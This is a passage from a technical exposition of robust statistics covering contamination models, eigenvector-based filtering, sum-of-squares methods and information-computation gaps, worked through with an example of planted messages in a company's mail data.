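Suppose the company no longer knows that honest data are normal, only that their variance is at most 1. In one case, 1 per cent of honest values are +10 and the rest are 0. In the other, 1 per cent are −10 and the rest are 0. The variance is 0.99 in both cases, and the means are 0.1 and −0.1. A strong adversary with η = 0.01 can replace essentially all the nonzero values with zeros. The company then sees the same data in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.1 in one of them. For normal data, the corresponding error is about 0.025.

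The adversary does the most damage by deleting or imitating rare, extreme honest values, so the damage depends on how far from the mean a fraction η of the honest data could lie. If the variance is at most 1, that distance is at most about 1/√η, and moving a fraction η of the data that far shifts the mean by about √η. If the k-th absolute moment (the average of |x − θ|ᵏ) is at most 1, the distance is at most about η^(−1/k) and the shift is about η^(1−1/k). For sub-Gaussian data, which have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's but an otherwise unknown shape, the distance is about √ln(1/η) and the shift is about η√ln(1/η).

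| Assumption about honest data | Possible distance of a fraction η | Order of unavoidable error | Value for η = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | fixed by the known shape | η | 0.010 |
| Sub-Gaussian | √ln(1/η) | η√ln(1/η) | 0.021 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | η^(−1/4) | η^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Variance at most 1 | η^(−1/2) | √η | 0.100 |

Statisticians can achieve these orders in one dimension. Outside the normal case they use a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, because the median of a lopsided distribution can differ from its mean even without contamination. Some assumption about the distribution is essential. Diakonikolas and Kane consider distributions in which only one value has positive probability, η, and that value is the mean. With clean data, the analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat,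 but a strong adversary can remove every copy of that value and leave no information about the mean.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, find that the same limits apply to detecting a change in the mean of a data stream. If the data have k bounded moments, no procedure can reliably detect a change smaller than about η^(1−1/k), however long it runs. For a somewhat larger change κ, up to about 1, the detection delay is of order 1/κ², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on η.

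### Unequal and unknown contamination rates

A company that collects mail from several sources may trust some more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that data point i is corrupt with a known probability λᵢ. For data confined to a ball of radius r, they show that the smallest achievable squared error is of order

r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

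where N(t) is the number of points with λᵢ ≤ t. An estimator can reach it by choosing the best t, discarding every point with a higher rate, and averaging the rest. Suppose the company has 400 messages with rate 0.01 and 10,000 with rate 0.1. Using only the 400 gives 1/400 + 0.0001 = 0.0026, while using all of them gives about 0.0101, so it should discard the 10,000. If it had only 50 of the cleaner messages, they would give 0.0201, and it should use everything. The same rule is optimal up to constants for normal data in one dimension. In D dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues leave a gap of √D between their upper and lower bounds on the squared error.

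A company that doesn't know η can still estimate θ well, because it can compute the median without η. For other problems, statisticians use Lepski's method, which computes an estimate for each of several guesses at η and keeps the smallest guess whose estimate is compatible with those for all larger guesses. Stating how accurate the estimate is is much harder. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) gives an explicit interval for known η under Huber contamination. With 95 per cent probability, the sample median is within √(2.1π)·(1.36/√n + η) of θ when 1/√n + η is small. For n = 10,000, this is ±0.035 if η = 0 and ±0.16 if η = 0.05. The company cannot tell from the data which applies, because the adversary's distribution may be arbitrarily close to the honest one.

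Suppose the company knows only that η is at most 0.05. Luo and Gao prove that the shortest interval that remains valid has length of order

1/√log n + 1/√log(1/η).

Even if the data happen to be clean, the length shrinks like 1/√log n instead of 1/√n. To halve it, the company would have to quadruple log n, for example by going from 10,000 messages to 10¹⁶.

The logarithm comes from the tails. Suppose the data are clean with mean 0, and the company wants to rule out the possibility that the true mean is Δ > 0 and up to 5 per cent of the values were planted. Compared with the data, a normal distribution with mean Δ has too few values on the left, which planted values could fill in. It also has too many on the right, by a factor of about e^(Δx) at the value x, and a Huber adversary cannot delete them. But honest values might make up only 95 per cent of the sample, which offsets the excess until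 x reaches about 0.05/Δ. The largest of n honest values is usually near √(2 ln n), so if Δ is less than about 0.05/√(2 ln n), the sample contains almost no values large enough to rule out a mean of Δ. Luo and Gao find that the interval can shrink faster when the honest distribution has lighter tails.

Luo and Gao's optimal interval uses quantiles at many levels and does not need η, but it is much wider at practical sample sizes. On 10,000 clean values, their formula gives about ±0.62, whereas the interval around the median gives ±0.16 if we assume η = 0.05. Under that assumption, the median interval can never become narrower than about ±0.13, but with the published constants, Luo and Gao's interval would need more than 10⁴⁰ values to become narrower than that.

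*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (October 2026) shows that, in D dimensions with η unknown, the smallest possible diameter of a confidence set is of order 1/√log(n/D) + 1/√log(1/η), compared with √(D/n) + η when η is known. The optimal set combines one-dimensional bounds in every direction, which is infeasible to compute. Any statistical query algorithm that guarantees a diameter of 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that simulating them takes a number of samples that grows like D to a power proportional to m. An algorithm that matches this lower bound starts from a robust estimate and uses linear programming to search for weights on the data points that make their moments, up to degree m, agree with those of a normal distribution centred on that estimate. Its diameter is of the optimal order plus a term of order 1/√m, so halving that term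 requires quadrupling m, which raises the sample size and running time to roughly their fourth power.

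## How can a high-dimensional mean be estimated robustly in polynomial time?

The sample mean is easy to corrupt, and Tukey's median is accurate but too slow to compute in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave a polynomial-time method that removes or down-weights enough of the planted points to make the mean of the remaining data accurate. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another method in the same year. Both methods rely on the fact that planted points cannot move the mean far in any direction without raising the variance along it.

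Suppose the company measures D = 10,000 independent quantities on each of n = 4 million messages, each quantity normal with variance 1, and a strong adversary controls a fraction η = 0.05 of the messages. Let θ be the vector of true means. A clean message is about √D = 100 from θ, usually between 98 and 102. The adversary places all of its messages at distance 100 from θ in the same direction. The company can discard messages much further than 100 from a rough centre, such as the coordinate-wise median, but this removes none of the planted ones. The sample mean is then off by 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with about 0.05 on clean data.

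If the adversary instead scattered its messages at distance 100 in random directions, the company might be unable to tell them from honest ones, but their effects would largely cancel out, moving the mean by only about 0.01. The company therefore needs to find only what Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers", which push the mean in a common direction.

Along the adversary's direction, the honest messages have variance 1, but the whole sample has variance

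0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² ≈ 476.

If the planted messages all sit at one point and move the mean by s, they add about s²(1−η)/η to the variance, which is 19s² here. To keep the variance below 1.2, the adversary must limit the shift to about 0.11. The company does not know the adversary's direction in advance, but it can compute the direction in which its data vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. A computer can find both quickly, even in 10,000 dimensions.

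### Stability

A normal-looking variance guarantees an accurate mean only if the honest data are well behaved, even after the adversary has deleted some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call the required property stability. A set S of clean points is (η, r)-stable if, for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1−η of S,

1. the average of v·(x−θ) over S′ is between −r and r, and
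2. the average of (v·(x−θ))² over S′ is within r²/η of 1.

Whichever 5 per cent of the honest messages the adversary deletes, the mean of the rest stays within r of θ in every direction, and their spread around θ stays close to 1. For normal data, the mean shifts most when the adversary deletes the largest 5 per cent of the values in one direction, which lowers the average of the rest by about 0.11. Deleting the 5 per cent of values furthest from θ on either side changes the spread most, lowering the average squared deviation from θ from 1 to about 0.76. In a very large sample, r ≈ 0.11 satisfies both conditions.

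The smallest achievable r depends on the tails of the honest distribution. If the data are sub-Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a sample of order D/η², or 4 million messages here, is stable with r of order η√log(1/η). If the company knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, a sample of order D/η is enough, up to logarithmic factors, but r is of order √η. If the variance is 1 in every direction and the k-th moments are bounded, r is of order η^(1−1/k). In each case, r has the same order as the unavoidable error.

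The key lemma connects stability to accuracy. Suppose the adversary changes at most a fraction η of a stable set, and the largest eigenvalue of the resulting sample covariance matrix is 1+λ, with λ ≥ 0. Then the sample mean is within a constant multiple of

r + √(ηλ)

of θ. To prove this, split the sample into the surviving honest messages and the planted ones, and let g be the distance between the means of the two groups. The variance of the whole sample along the line joining these means has three parts: the variance within the honest group times 1−η, the variance within the planted group times η, and η(1−η)g². Stability keeps the variance of the honest group from falling much below 1, and the variance of the planted group cannot be negative. Since the total is at most 1+λ, there is little room for g², and g is at most of order r/η + √(λ/η). The sample mean is ηg from the honest group's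 mean, which is itself within r of θ. Adding the two distances gives the lemma.

With r = 0.11 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.1, the error is at most about 0.25. The company can compute the eigenvalue from the corrupted data, so it can use the lemma to certify the estimate's accuracy without knowing which messages are planted. If the eigenvalue is large, the company has to remove messages until it is no longer large.

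### The filter

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version of the filter that needs only stability:

1. Compute the sample mean, the largest eigenvalue 1+λ of the sample covariance matrix, and its direction v.
2. If λ is at most 8r²/η, return the sample mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, give each message a score, the square of its distance from the sample mean along v.
4. Set the score to zero for all but the ηn messages with the highest scores.
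5. Remove each message with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

In the example, step 2 accepts eigenvalues up to about 2.9. In the first round, each planted message is 95 from the sample mean along v and scores 9,025, while honest messages score about 26 on average. The 200,000 messages with the highest scores are all planted, and the filter removes exactly those.

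The filter may also remove honest messages. Suppose the adversary plants only 40,000 messages, at distance 20 from θ. The variance along their direction is about 5, and each planted message has a score of 392. The 200,000 highest-scoring messages then include 160,000 honest ones, with an average score of about 6. The filter removes all 40,000 planted messages and about 2,500 honest ones.

In each round, the filter removes, on average, at least as many planted messages as honest ones, because planted messages account for at least half the total of the ηn highest scores. Before step 4, all the scores add up to n(1+λ). Honest messages account for only slightly more than n of this, because the honest set is stable and the lemma limits how far the sample mean can be from θ. Planted messages account for at least ⅔nλ. There are at most ηn of them, so the ηn highest scores must also add up to at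 least ⅔nλ, which is more than 5nr²/η when λ > 8r²/η. Honest messages contribute only about 2nr²/η of that, because removing any ηn messages from a stable set barely changes its average square.

The proof then counts errors, which are planted messages still in the sample and honest messages missing from it. There are at most 2ηn at the start, or 400,000 in the example, and the expected number never increases, so the probability that it ever exceeds 6ηn is at most ⅓. If it never does, the surviving sample is close enough to the honest one for the lemma to apply when the filter stops. The proof therefore assumes stability at the larger rate 6η. The filter has to stop because each round removes at least the highest-scoring message.

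The company can reduce the failure probability below ⅓. If it makes the removal decisions in step 5 independently, the failure probability becomes exponentially small in ηn. If it lowers each message's weight in proportion to its score instead of removing messages at random, the filter cannot fail on a stable sample. It can also draw one random cutoff between zero and the highest score and remove every message that scores above it. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the random cutoff typically needs a small, constant number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers, while reweighting may need up to ηn rounds.

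For normal data, the filter can be deterministic. The company can find a cutoff along v beyond which there are more than four times as many messages as the normal tail bound allows. More than two-thirds of the messages beyond that cutoff are planted. This method requires knowing how the tail of the distribution behaves, which a variance bound alone does not provide.

Klivans, Long and Servedio had already looked for outliers along the top eigenvector in 2009, to learn linear classifiers under malicious noise. Their method removed only points too extreme to be uncorrupted, and its error grows with the logarithm of the dimension. The later filters can also remove some uncorrupted points, and their error does not depend on the dimension.

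For normal data with known covariance, the filter's error is of order η√log(1/η) under strong contamination. At η = 0.05, this is 0.087 without constants, while the best possible error is of order η, or 0.05. Under Huber contamination, a more elaborate filter removes the logarithmic factor. It keeps filtering while many eigenvalues are noticeably above 1. When only a few are left, it uses an exhaustive search in those directions and the sample mean in the others. If we know only that the honest data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the filter's error is of order √η, which is also the best possible.

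### Convex programming and dimension halving

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave an algorithm that assigns weights to messages instead of removing them. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1−η)n), so the company cannot base its estimate on only a few messages. The algorithm searches for weights that give the data a variance close to 1 in every direction. Equal weights on the surviving honest messages meet this condition, so a solution exists. By a version of the lemma, any weights that meet it give an accurate weighted mean.

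If the company knew θ, it could find the weights by convex optimisation, because the average squared distance from a fixed point is linear in the weights. Without θ, it has to measure the variance around the weighted mean, which changes with the weights, so the problem is no longer convex. The algorithm gets around this by finding a separating hyperplane. It computes the mean and the direction v of greatest variance under the current weights, then holds both fixed. In the example, the average squared distance from that mean along v is 476 under equal weights on all the messages, but 1 + 5² = 26 under equal weights on the honest messages alone. A linear inequality therefore excludes the current weights without excluding the ideal ones, even though the company does not know them.

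The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm in convex optimisation, uses such inequalities to shrink the region that can contain the solution, and it finishes in polynomially many steps. This approach needs no randomness, and Diakonikolas and colleagues found that it used slightly fewer samples than their filter, but it is much slower in practice.

Lai, Rao and Vempala use the ordinary sample mean in the directions where it is accurate. After they discard extreme outliers, the total variance over all 10,000 dimensions is at most slightly above 10,000. The honest messages contribute almost 1 in every direction, so in at least half of the directions the variance can be only slightly higher than that. By an argument like the lemma's, the sample mean is accurate in the space spanned by the 5,000 directions of least variance. The algorithm keeps the sample mean there, projects the data onto the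 other 5,000 directions, and repeats. After about 13 halvings, a single direction remains, where the company can use the median.

The errors from different rounds are perpendicular to one another, so the square of the total error is the sum of their squares. Thirteen equal errors combine to √13 ≈ 3.6 times one of them, and under Huber contamination the total error is of order η√log(1/η)·√log D. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the factor √log D, but they note that Lai, Rao and Vempala proved guarantees for more general types of distributions.

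### Making the algorithms practical

The minimum volume ellipsoid, an older estimator that generalises the interquartile range, has the same drawback as Tukey's median, and the heuristics that approximate either of them work badly as D grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), by the same six authors as the 2016 paper, aimed to answer Huber's call for practical alternatives. It reduced the number of samples needed to learn a normal distribution with unknown covariance from order D³ to order D², up to logarithmic factors, and extended the guarantees to honest data under much weaker distributional assumptions. The six also ran their estimators on synthetic and genetic data. Diakonikolas and Kane fairly describe the improvement on the genetic data as a proof of concept. It is evidence that the methods run on real data and can help, but unlike the theorems, which cover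 every adversary, an experiment tests only the outliers it includes.

Filtering can still be slow. One round takes time roughly proportional to nD, the number of entries in the data, which is 40 billion in the example. If the adversary spreads its messages over 100 perpendicular directions, with 2,000 in each, the variance is about 6 in each of these directions, and the filter may need about 100 rounds to clear them. In 2019, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge found an estimator whose total running time is nearly proportional to nD when η is constant. It starts with a guess for θ and measures the spread around this guess instead of around the weighted mean. The search for weights then becomes a semidefinite programme (a convex problem over matrices) of a kind that has fast approximate solvers. The solver either finds weights that give an accurate mean or indicates how to improve the guess.

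Simpler methods adjust the weights step by step to reduce the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. This problem is not convex, so such a method could in principle get stuck at bad weights. Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi showed that the weighted mean is already accurate at any approximate stationary point, where small changes in the weights bring almost no improvement. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then proved that these points are also nearly the best possible if η < ⅓. For η ≥ ⅓, they can be arbitrarily far from the best.

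Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, explain this good behaviour by comparing the problem with a convex one that the company cannot see. The hidden objective measures the spread around the true mean θ instead of the weighted mean, and subtracts the true covariance. They prove that, up to a small error, this objective rises at least in proportion to (1−η)/η times the square of the distance between the weighted mean and the mean at the optimum. For η = 0.05, this factor is 19. The scores that a filter computes are approximately a gradient of the hidden objective, so a method that follows them makes progress on the convex problem. The proof requires the factor to be greater than 2, or equivalently η < ⅓. (Strictly, the η in this condition is a trimming fraction that the company sets slightly above the contamination rate.)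 The same threshold appeared in their numerical experiments with all four algorithms they analyse.

Each of these algorithms computes one top eigenvector per step. For three of them, the error from stopping after T steps falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The fourth, which Oliveira and colleagues designed to match the shape of the hidden objective, needs only 4 times as many but must also solve a quadratic programme at each step.

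In their result, the error due to random sampling depends on the effective rank instead of D. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. Suppose the company's 10,000 quantities have variance 1 in 100 directions and 0.01 in the remaining 9,900. The total variance is 199, so the sampling error is about the same as for 199 quantities with variance 1. The company can run the algorithms without knowing how many moments the honest distribution has. The error is of the optimal order if the company knows the covariance matrix, or knows that the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, the error includes an additional term of order √η.

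### Covariance and regression

If x has mean zero, its covariance matrix Σ is the mean of xxᵀ, the matrix of products of pairs of coordinates of x, so a filter can estimate it. When the mean is unknown, the company can pair up the messages and subtract one from the other in each pair. The differences have mean zero and covariance 2Σ, but the contamination rate rises to 2η.

The difficulty is that a filter needs to know how much honest data vary, and the variation of xxᵀ depends on Σ, which is the unknown. For normal data, Diakonikolas and colleagues use an explicit formula for this dependence. If A is a symmetric matrix, the variance of the sum of the entries of xxᵀ, weighted by the entries of A, is

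2‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An upper bound on Σ therefore gives an upper bound on the variation of xxᵀ. The company can start with twice the sample covariance, because the adversary can inflate the sample covariance greatly but cannot shrink it by much. A filter for data with bounded covariance then estimates Σ with an error of order √η times the current upper bound, which gives a smaller upper bound for the next round.

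In one direction with true variance 1, the planted messages raised the sample variance to 476, so the first upper bound is 952. If the constant in the error were exactly 1, the next bounds would be about 214, 49, 12 and 3.7, and later ones would settle at about 1.3.

At that point the relative error is of order √η. Because the company knows Σ roughly, it can use the light tails of the normal distribution to filter more strictly, and further rounds reduce the error to order η log(1/η). The company then estimates the mean, which gives a normal distribution whose total variation distance from the honest one is also of order η log(1/η). This requires a sample of order D²/η² up to logarithmic factors, or about 40 billion messages for D = 10,000 and η = 0.05. Even clean data would require a sample of order D², since Σ has about 50 million separate entries.

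These algorithms take η as an input, but the company can use them without knowing it. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for a series of guesses at η, each a constant factor larger than the last, and then holding a tournament between the resulting distributions. For every pair P and Q, the company eliminates Q if the share of messages in the region where P has the higher density is much larger than that region's probability under Q. The distance from any surviving distribution to the honest one is at most a constant times the best candidate's distance, plus an error of order η.

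Linear regression reduces to estimating a mean in a different way. Suppose the company wants to predict the time y that a user spends reading a message from its measurements x, and that y = β·x + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. Least squares chooses the vector w that minimises the average of (w·x − y)². The gradient of this expression for one message is

2((w−β)·x − e)x,

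and its mean over honest messages is 2E[xxᵀ](w−β), where E[xxᵀ] is the average of xxᵀ over honest mail. If x varies in every direction, this mean is zero only at w = β. Gradient descent finds β by moving w against the average gradient, but a single planted message with an extreme y can turn the average in any direction. Two groups proposed replacing the average at every step with a robust estimate of the mean.

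The robust estimate is accurate if the gradients of honest messages have bounded covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this holds when x has bounded fourth moments, but the bound grows like 1 + |w−β|², so a bad starting point makes the gradients harder to estimate. If the company knows β to within a distance R greater than 1, the procedure estimates β with error of order √η·R. The company can repeat the procedure with this smaller distance until the error is of order √η. For normally distributed x, later algorithms come close to the best possible error.

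### Sum-of-squares proofs

All filters for the mean compare the variance of the data with the variance that honest data should have. Suppose the company knows that its honest data have bounded fourth moments but does not know their covariance. A high variance in one direction may then be genuine, and the filter's error guarantee is of order √η (0.22 at η = 0.05), although the best possible error is of order η^(3/4) (0.11). The company could look for directions with abnormally large fourth moments, but finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is NP-hard in general, whereas finding the direction with the largest variance is easy.

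With unlimited time, an algorithm could search for any set of n points that agrees with the contaminated sample in at least (1−η)n places and has bounded fourth moments in every direction. The original honest sample is one such set. Any set the search finds differs from the honest sample in at most 2ηn places, and because both sets have bounded fourth moments, their means differ by at most order η^(3/4). The mean of any set the search finds is therefore a good estimate.

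In 2018, Hopkins and Li and, independently, Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer turned such arguments into polynomial-time algorithms by using sum-of-squares proofs. Such a proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x−y)² + y². Semidefinite programming can search for proofs of a fixed degree in polynomial time. The algorithm searches for a consistent list of values for the low-degree averages that a suitable set of points would have, which is much easier than finding the set itself. Because every step of the argument above has a sum-of-squares proof, the conclusion also holds for these values, and the algorithm can read an accurate mean off the list.

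This requires the honest distribution's moments to be bounded and those bounds to have sum-of-squares proofs. It also requires far more data. When the method uses k moments, the sample size grows like D to a power proportional to k. For the company's 10,000 quantities, even D² is 100 million.

Higher moments also help when the honest data form several clusters. The company's mail might be a mixture of newsletters, invoices and personal letters, each normally distributed around its own centre. Diakonikolas and colleagues had already given an algorithm for a constant number of such clusters when they are spherical. Its error in total variation distance is of order √η, up to logarithmic factors. The 2018 methods, including one by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than earlier efficient methods required. For a single mean with unknown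 covariance, lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that no efficient method can improve on √η with far fewer than D² samples, so at least some of the extra data that the sum-of-squares approach needs may be unavoidable.

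## When does efficient computation cost accuracy?

For normal data under strong contamination, the filter's error exceeds the best possible error by a factor of order √log(1/η). Such a difference between what is achievable with unlimited computing time and what efficient algorithms achieve is called an information-computation gap. A better algorithm might close this gap, and theorists cannot yet prove that none exists. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that the inputs to such problems are drawn at random from a specific distribution, and that current techniques seem unable to derive the problems' hardness from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Theorists therefore rely on indirect evidence, and in robust statistics much of it comes from a single construction.

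### A hidden direction

Suppose the company's D = 10,000 quantities follow a standard normal distribution in every direction except one, v, which the company does not know. Along v, the data follow some other distribution A. Finding v is called non-Gaussian component analysis. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) showed that finding v is hard for SQ algorithms if the first m moments of A (the averages of x, x², ..., xᵐ) equal those of the standard normal distribution.

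An adversary with η = 0.05 can give the company's sample the same means, covariances and third moments as standard normal data just by adding messages. Let the honest messages have mean zero, with variance 0.2 along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The adversary plants half of its messages around +3.9 along v and half around −3.9, each group with variance 1 in every direction. The mean and the third moment are zero by symmetry, and the variance along v is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (1 + 3.9²) ≈ 1.

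A procedure that estimates the honest variance in every direction to within a factor of 2 would return at most 0.4 along v. On clean standard normal data, it would return at least 0.5 in every direction. The procedure could therefore detect whether there is a hidden direction, so if detection is hard, estimating the variance this accurately is hard too.

With unlimited time, the company could examine the shape of the data along every direction in a fine grid. On the order of D samples would be enough, but the number of directions grows exponentially with D.

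A faster approach is to look at higher moments. Suppose the company picks an arbitrary direction w, and let t be the cosine of the angle between w and v. The data along w are t times a draw from A plus √(1−t²) times an independent normal variable. Because the first m moments match those of a normal distribution, the first difference appears in moment m+1 and is of order tᵐ⁺¹. In 10,000 dimensions, t is typically about 1/√D = 0.01, so for m = 3 the difference is about 10⁻⁸, and the company would need about 10¹⁶ messages to detect it in one direction. A method that combines all the fourth moments in one matrix calculation needs about D² = 10⁸ messages. For general m, the corresponding method needs about D^((m+1)/2).

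### What counts as evidence

An SQ lower bound is an unconditional theorem, but it covers only algorithms that use the data through approximate averages. The proof for the hidden direction v uses the fact that high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Unless a query's tolerance is very small, its answer for nearly all of these directions is almost the same as for purely normal data, so it rules out only a few candidates for v. An SQ algorithm therefore needs either a huge number of queries or answers so precise that simulating them takes a very large sample. SQ lower bounds apply to filters, moment methods and most local search methods, but not to algorithms that use exact relations between individual data points.

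Low-degree lower bounds concern tests that compute a polynomial f of all the numbers in the dataset. Let Q be the distribution of purely normal data and P the distribution with a hidden direction. The low-degree advantage is the maximum of

(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f]

over all polynomials up to a given degree. If it stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of that degree can reliably separate P from Q. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that for sufficiently symmetric problems with some random noise, failure at degrees slightly above the logarithm of the problem size means that every polynomial-time algorithm fails.

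Sum-of-squares lower bounds concern semidefinite programmes that search for proofs of a fixed degree. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) proved that if A matches m moments and meets some mild conditions, these programmes cannot prove that purely normal data have no hidden direction when given noticeably fewer than D^((m+1)/2) samples. The result covers degrees up to roughly √log D, but not much higher degrees or other kinds of algorithm. The proof technique also implies the corresponding low-degree and SQ bounds.

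A reduction can rule out all efficient algorithms, but only if some other problem is hard. One common choice is planted clique, the problem of finding a group of vertices that are all connected to one another in an otherwise random graph. In a graph with a million vertices, exhaustive search can find a planted group of slightly more than 40, while the known efficient algorithms need a group of about 1,000. Reductions are difficult to construct because they must turn random instances of the problem assumed hard into random instances of the problem being studied, with the right distribution. According to *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), no one knows how to do this even between closely related problems about random logical formulas with four and with three variables per clause. For the hidden direction, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues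 knew of reductions only when A is essentially a mixture of normal distributions, and those start from learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography.

### Algorithms that escape the bounds

Suppose the data along v take only the values +1 and −1, with equal probability. Zadik and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for this case that needs D + 1 messages, or 10,001 when D is 10,000. Low-degree bounds suggest that an efficient algorithm would need on the order of D² messages, or about 100 million, because the first three moments match those of a normal distribution.

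Any 10,001 vectors in 10,000 dimensions add up to zero when multiplied by suitable coefficients λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Their values along v, which are all +1 or −1, also add up to zero when multiplied by the same coefficients. The company can compute the coefficients, and then only has to find the signs that make ±λ₁ ± λ₂ ± … exactly zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), can do this in polynomial time. Once the company knows the signs, it can calculate v.

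The statistical query (SQ) lower bounds known in 2021 did not cover distributions with only a few possible values, but later ones do. Lattice methods can therefore solve some problems that are hard for SQ algorithms as well as for low-degree and sum-of-squares algorithms. Gaussian elimination had long been a similar exception, since it learns a parity function (whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd) from clean data, which is also hard for all three classes.

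Both methods fail if the data contain a little noise, because the linear relation then holds only approximately and a vast number of sign patterns fit it about equally well. This is why theorists usually trust the bounds for noisy problems. In the example with variance 0.2, the honest and planted values are spread continuously along v, so a lattice method has no exact grid to find.

However, the low-degree conjecture can fail even for problems with noise. Buhai and colleagues refuted the version that predicts running times longer than polynomial. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructed random graphs on n vertices in which any set of up to about (log n)² edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But an algebraic test recognises the graphs in time proportional to the size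 of the input, even after random noise replaces a small constant fraction of the edges.

These graphs come from error-correcting codes, and the contaminated normal data have no obvious structure of this kind. But Mao also cites a noise-tolerant exception in robust subspace recovery, which means finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains many of the data points despite outliers. That problem falls outside Hopkins's conditions because the entries of its comparison distribution are not independent. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) still treats low-degree hardness as convincing evidence, but acknowledges that the conjecture has few rigorous implications. A low-degree bound for one problem now needs support from other evidence or from a long failure to find a better algorithm.

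### The normal mean under two adversaries

Suppose all variances are 1, the honest mean is 0.22 along v, and a strong adversary controls 5 per cent of the messages. It deletes the 5 per cent furthest in the direction of v and plants replacements at about −2.1 along v. The sample now has mean 0 and variance 1 along v, because the deletions lower the variance by as much as the planted messages raise it. A filter that checks only variances detects nothing unusual and returns 0, an error of 0.22. The unavoidable error at this contamination rate is about 0.13.

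A Huber adversary cannot delete messages, so nothing offsets the variance that its planted messages add. If they move the mean by δ, they add at least 19δ². The honest messages contribute 0.95, so the total variance stays at or below 1 only if δ is at most 0.051. In a very large sample, a variance of at most 1 therefore limits the error to about η. Polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of order η under Huber contamination.

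An algorithm can detect the strong adversary's simple attack from the third moment, so Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart constructed a more elaborate attack, which works when η is small. They start with a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 100η, then add a small polynomial to its density in a central interval. This changes at most a fraction η of the distribution, yet makes its first m moments equal to those of a normal distribution with mean 0, where m is of order log^(1/4)(1/η). The number of queries an SQ algorithm needs for error of order η therefore grows at least like D to a power of order m, even if each query's tolerance is as small as 1 divided by such a power of D. This number is not bounded by any polynomial in D and 1/η.

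They also found an algorithm with error of order η whose sample size and running time grow like D to a power of order √log(1/η). It starts with the ordinary filter, then compares higher moments with those of a normal distribution. If some differ, it constructs a polynomial whose average differs from its average under the normal distribution, and removes messages on which that polynomial takes extreme values. Eventually the moments match in all but a few directions, and it searches those exhaustively.

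For a fixed η, this algorithm runs in time polynomial in D, though the exponent may be large. Its gain is modest, since √log(1/η) is 1.7 at η = 0.05, 2.1 at η = 0.01 and 3.7 at η = 0.000001. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues found the same obstacle for sum-of-squares methods, which need about D^(q/2) messages to improve on the filter's error by a factor of order q². In October 2026, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* still listed the gap under total variation contamination as established, but described estimation under Huber contamination as having essentially no such gap, even if η is unknown.

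Covariance estimation has a similar gap. Under strong contamination, polynomial-time SQ algorithms cannot achieve error below order η log(1/η) in the variance along the worst direction. Under Huber contamination, an algorithm achieves error of order η in time polynomial in D but superpolynomial in 1/η.

### Sparse means

More data can close some of the accuracy gaps between efficient algorithms and exhaustive search. Suppose the company knows that at most k = 30 of its D = 10,000 means differ from zero. With clean data, it can average each quantity separately and keep only the averages far from zero, which takes a sample of order k log D, or about 280 messages if we ignore constants. With contamination, a sample of the same order is enough for an exhaustive search, but that search must consider more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 quantities out of 10,000. The known efficient algorithms need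 a sample of order k² log D, or about 8,300 messages.

To see where k² comes from, suppose the 30 non-zero means all equal s. A Huber adversary plants messages in which these quantities average −s(1−η)/η, which makes their overall means zero. The averages then no longer distinguish these 30 quantities from the rest, but any two of them have covariance s²(1−η)/η. If the vector of means has a fixed length, s² is proportional to 1/k, so the company needs a sample of order k², up to logarithmic factors, to tell a covariance that small apart from random fluctuation.

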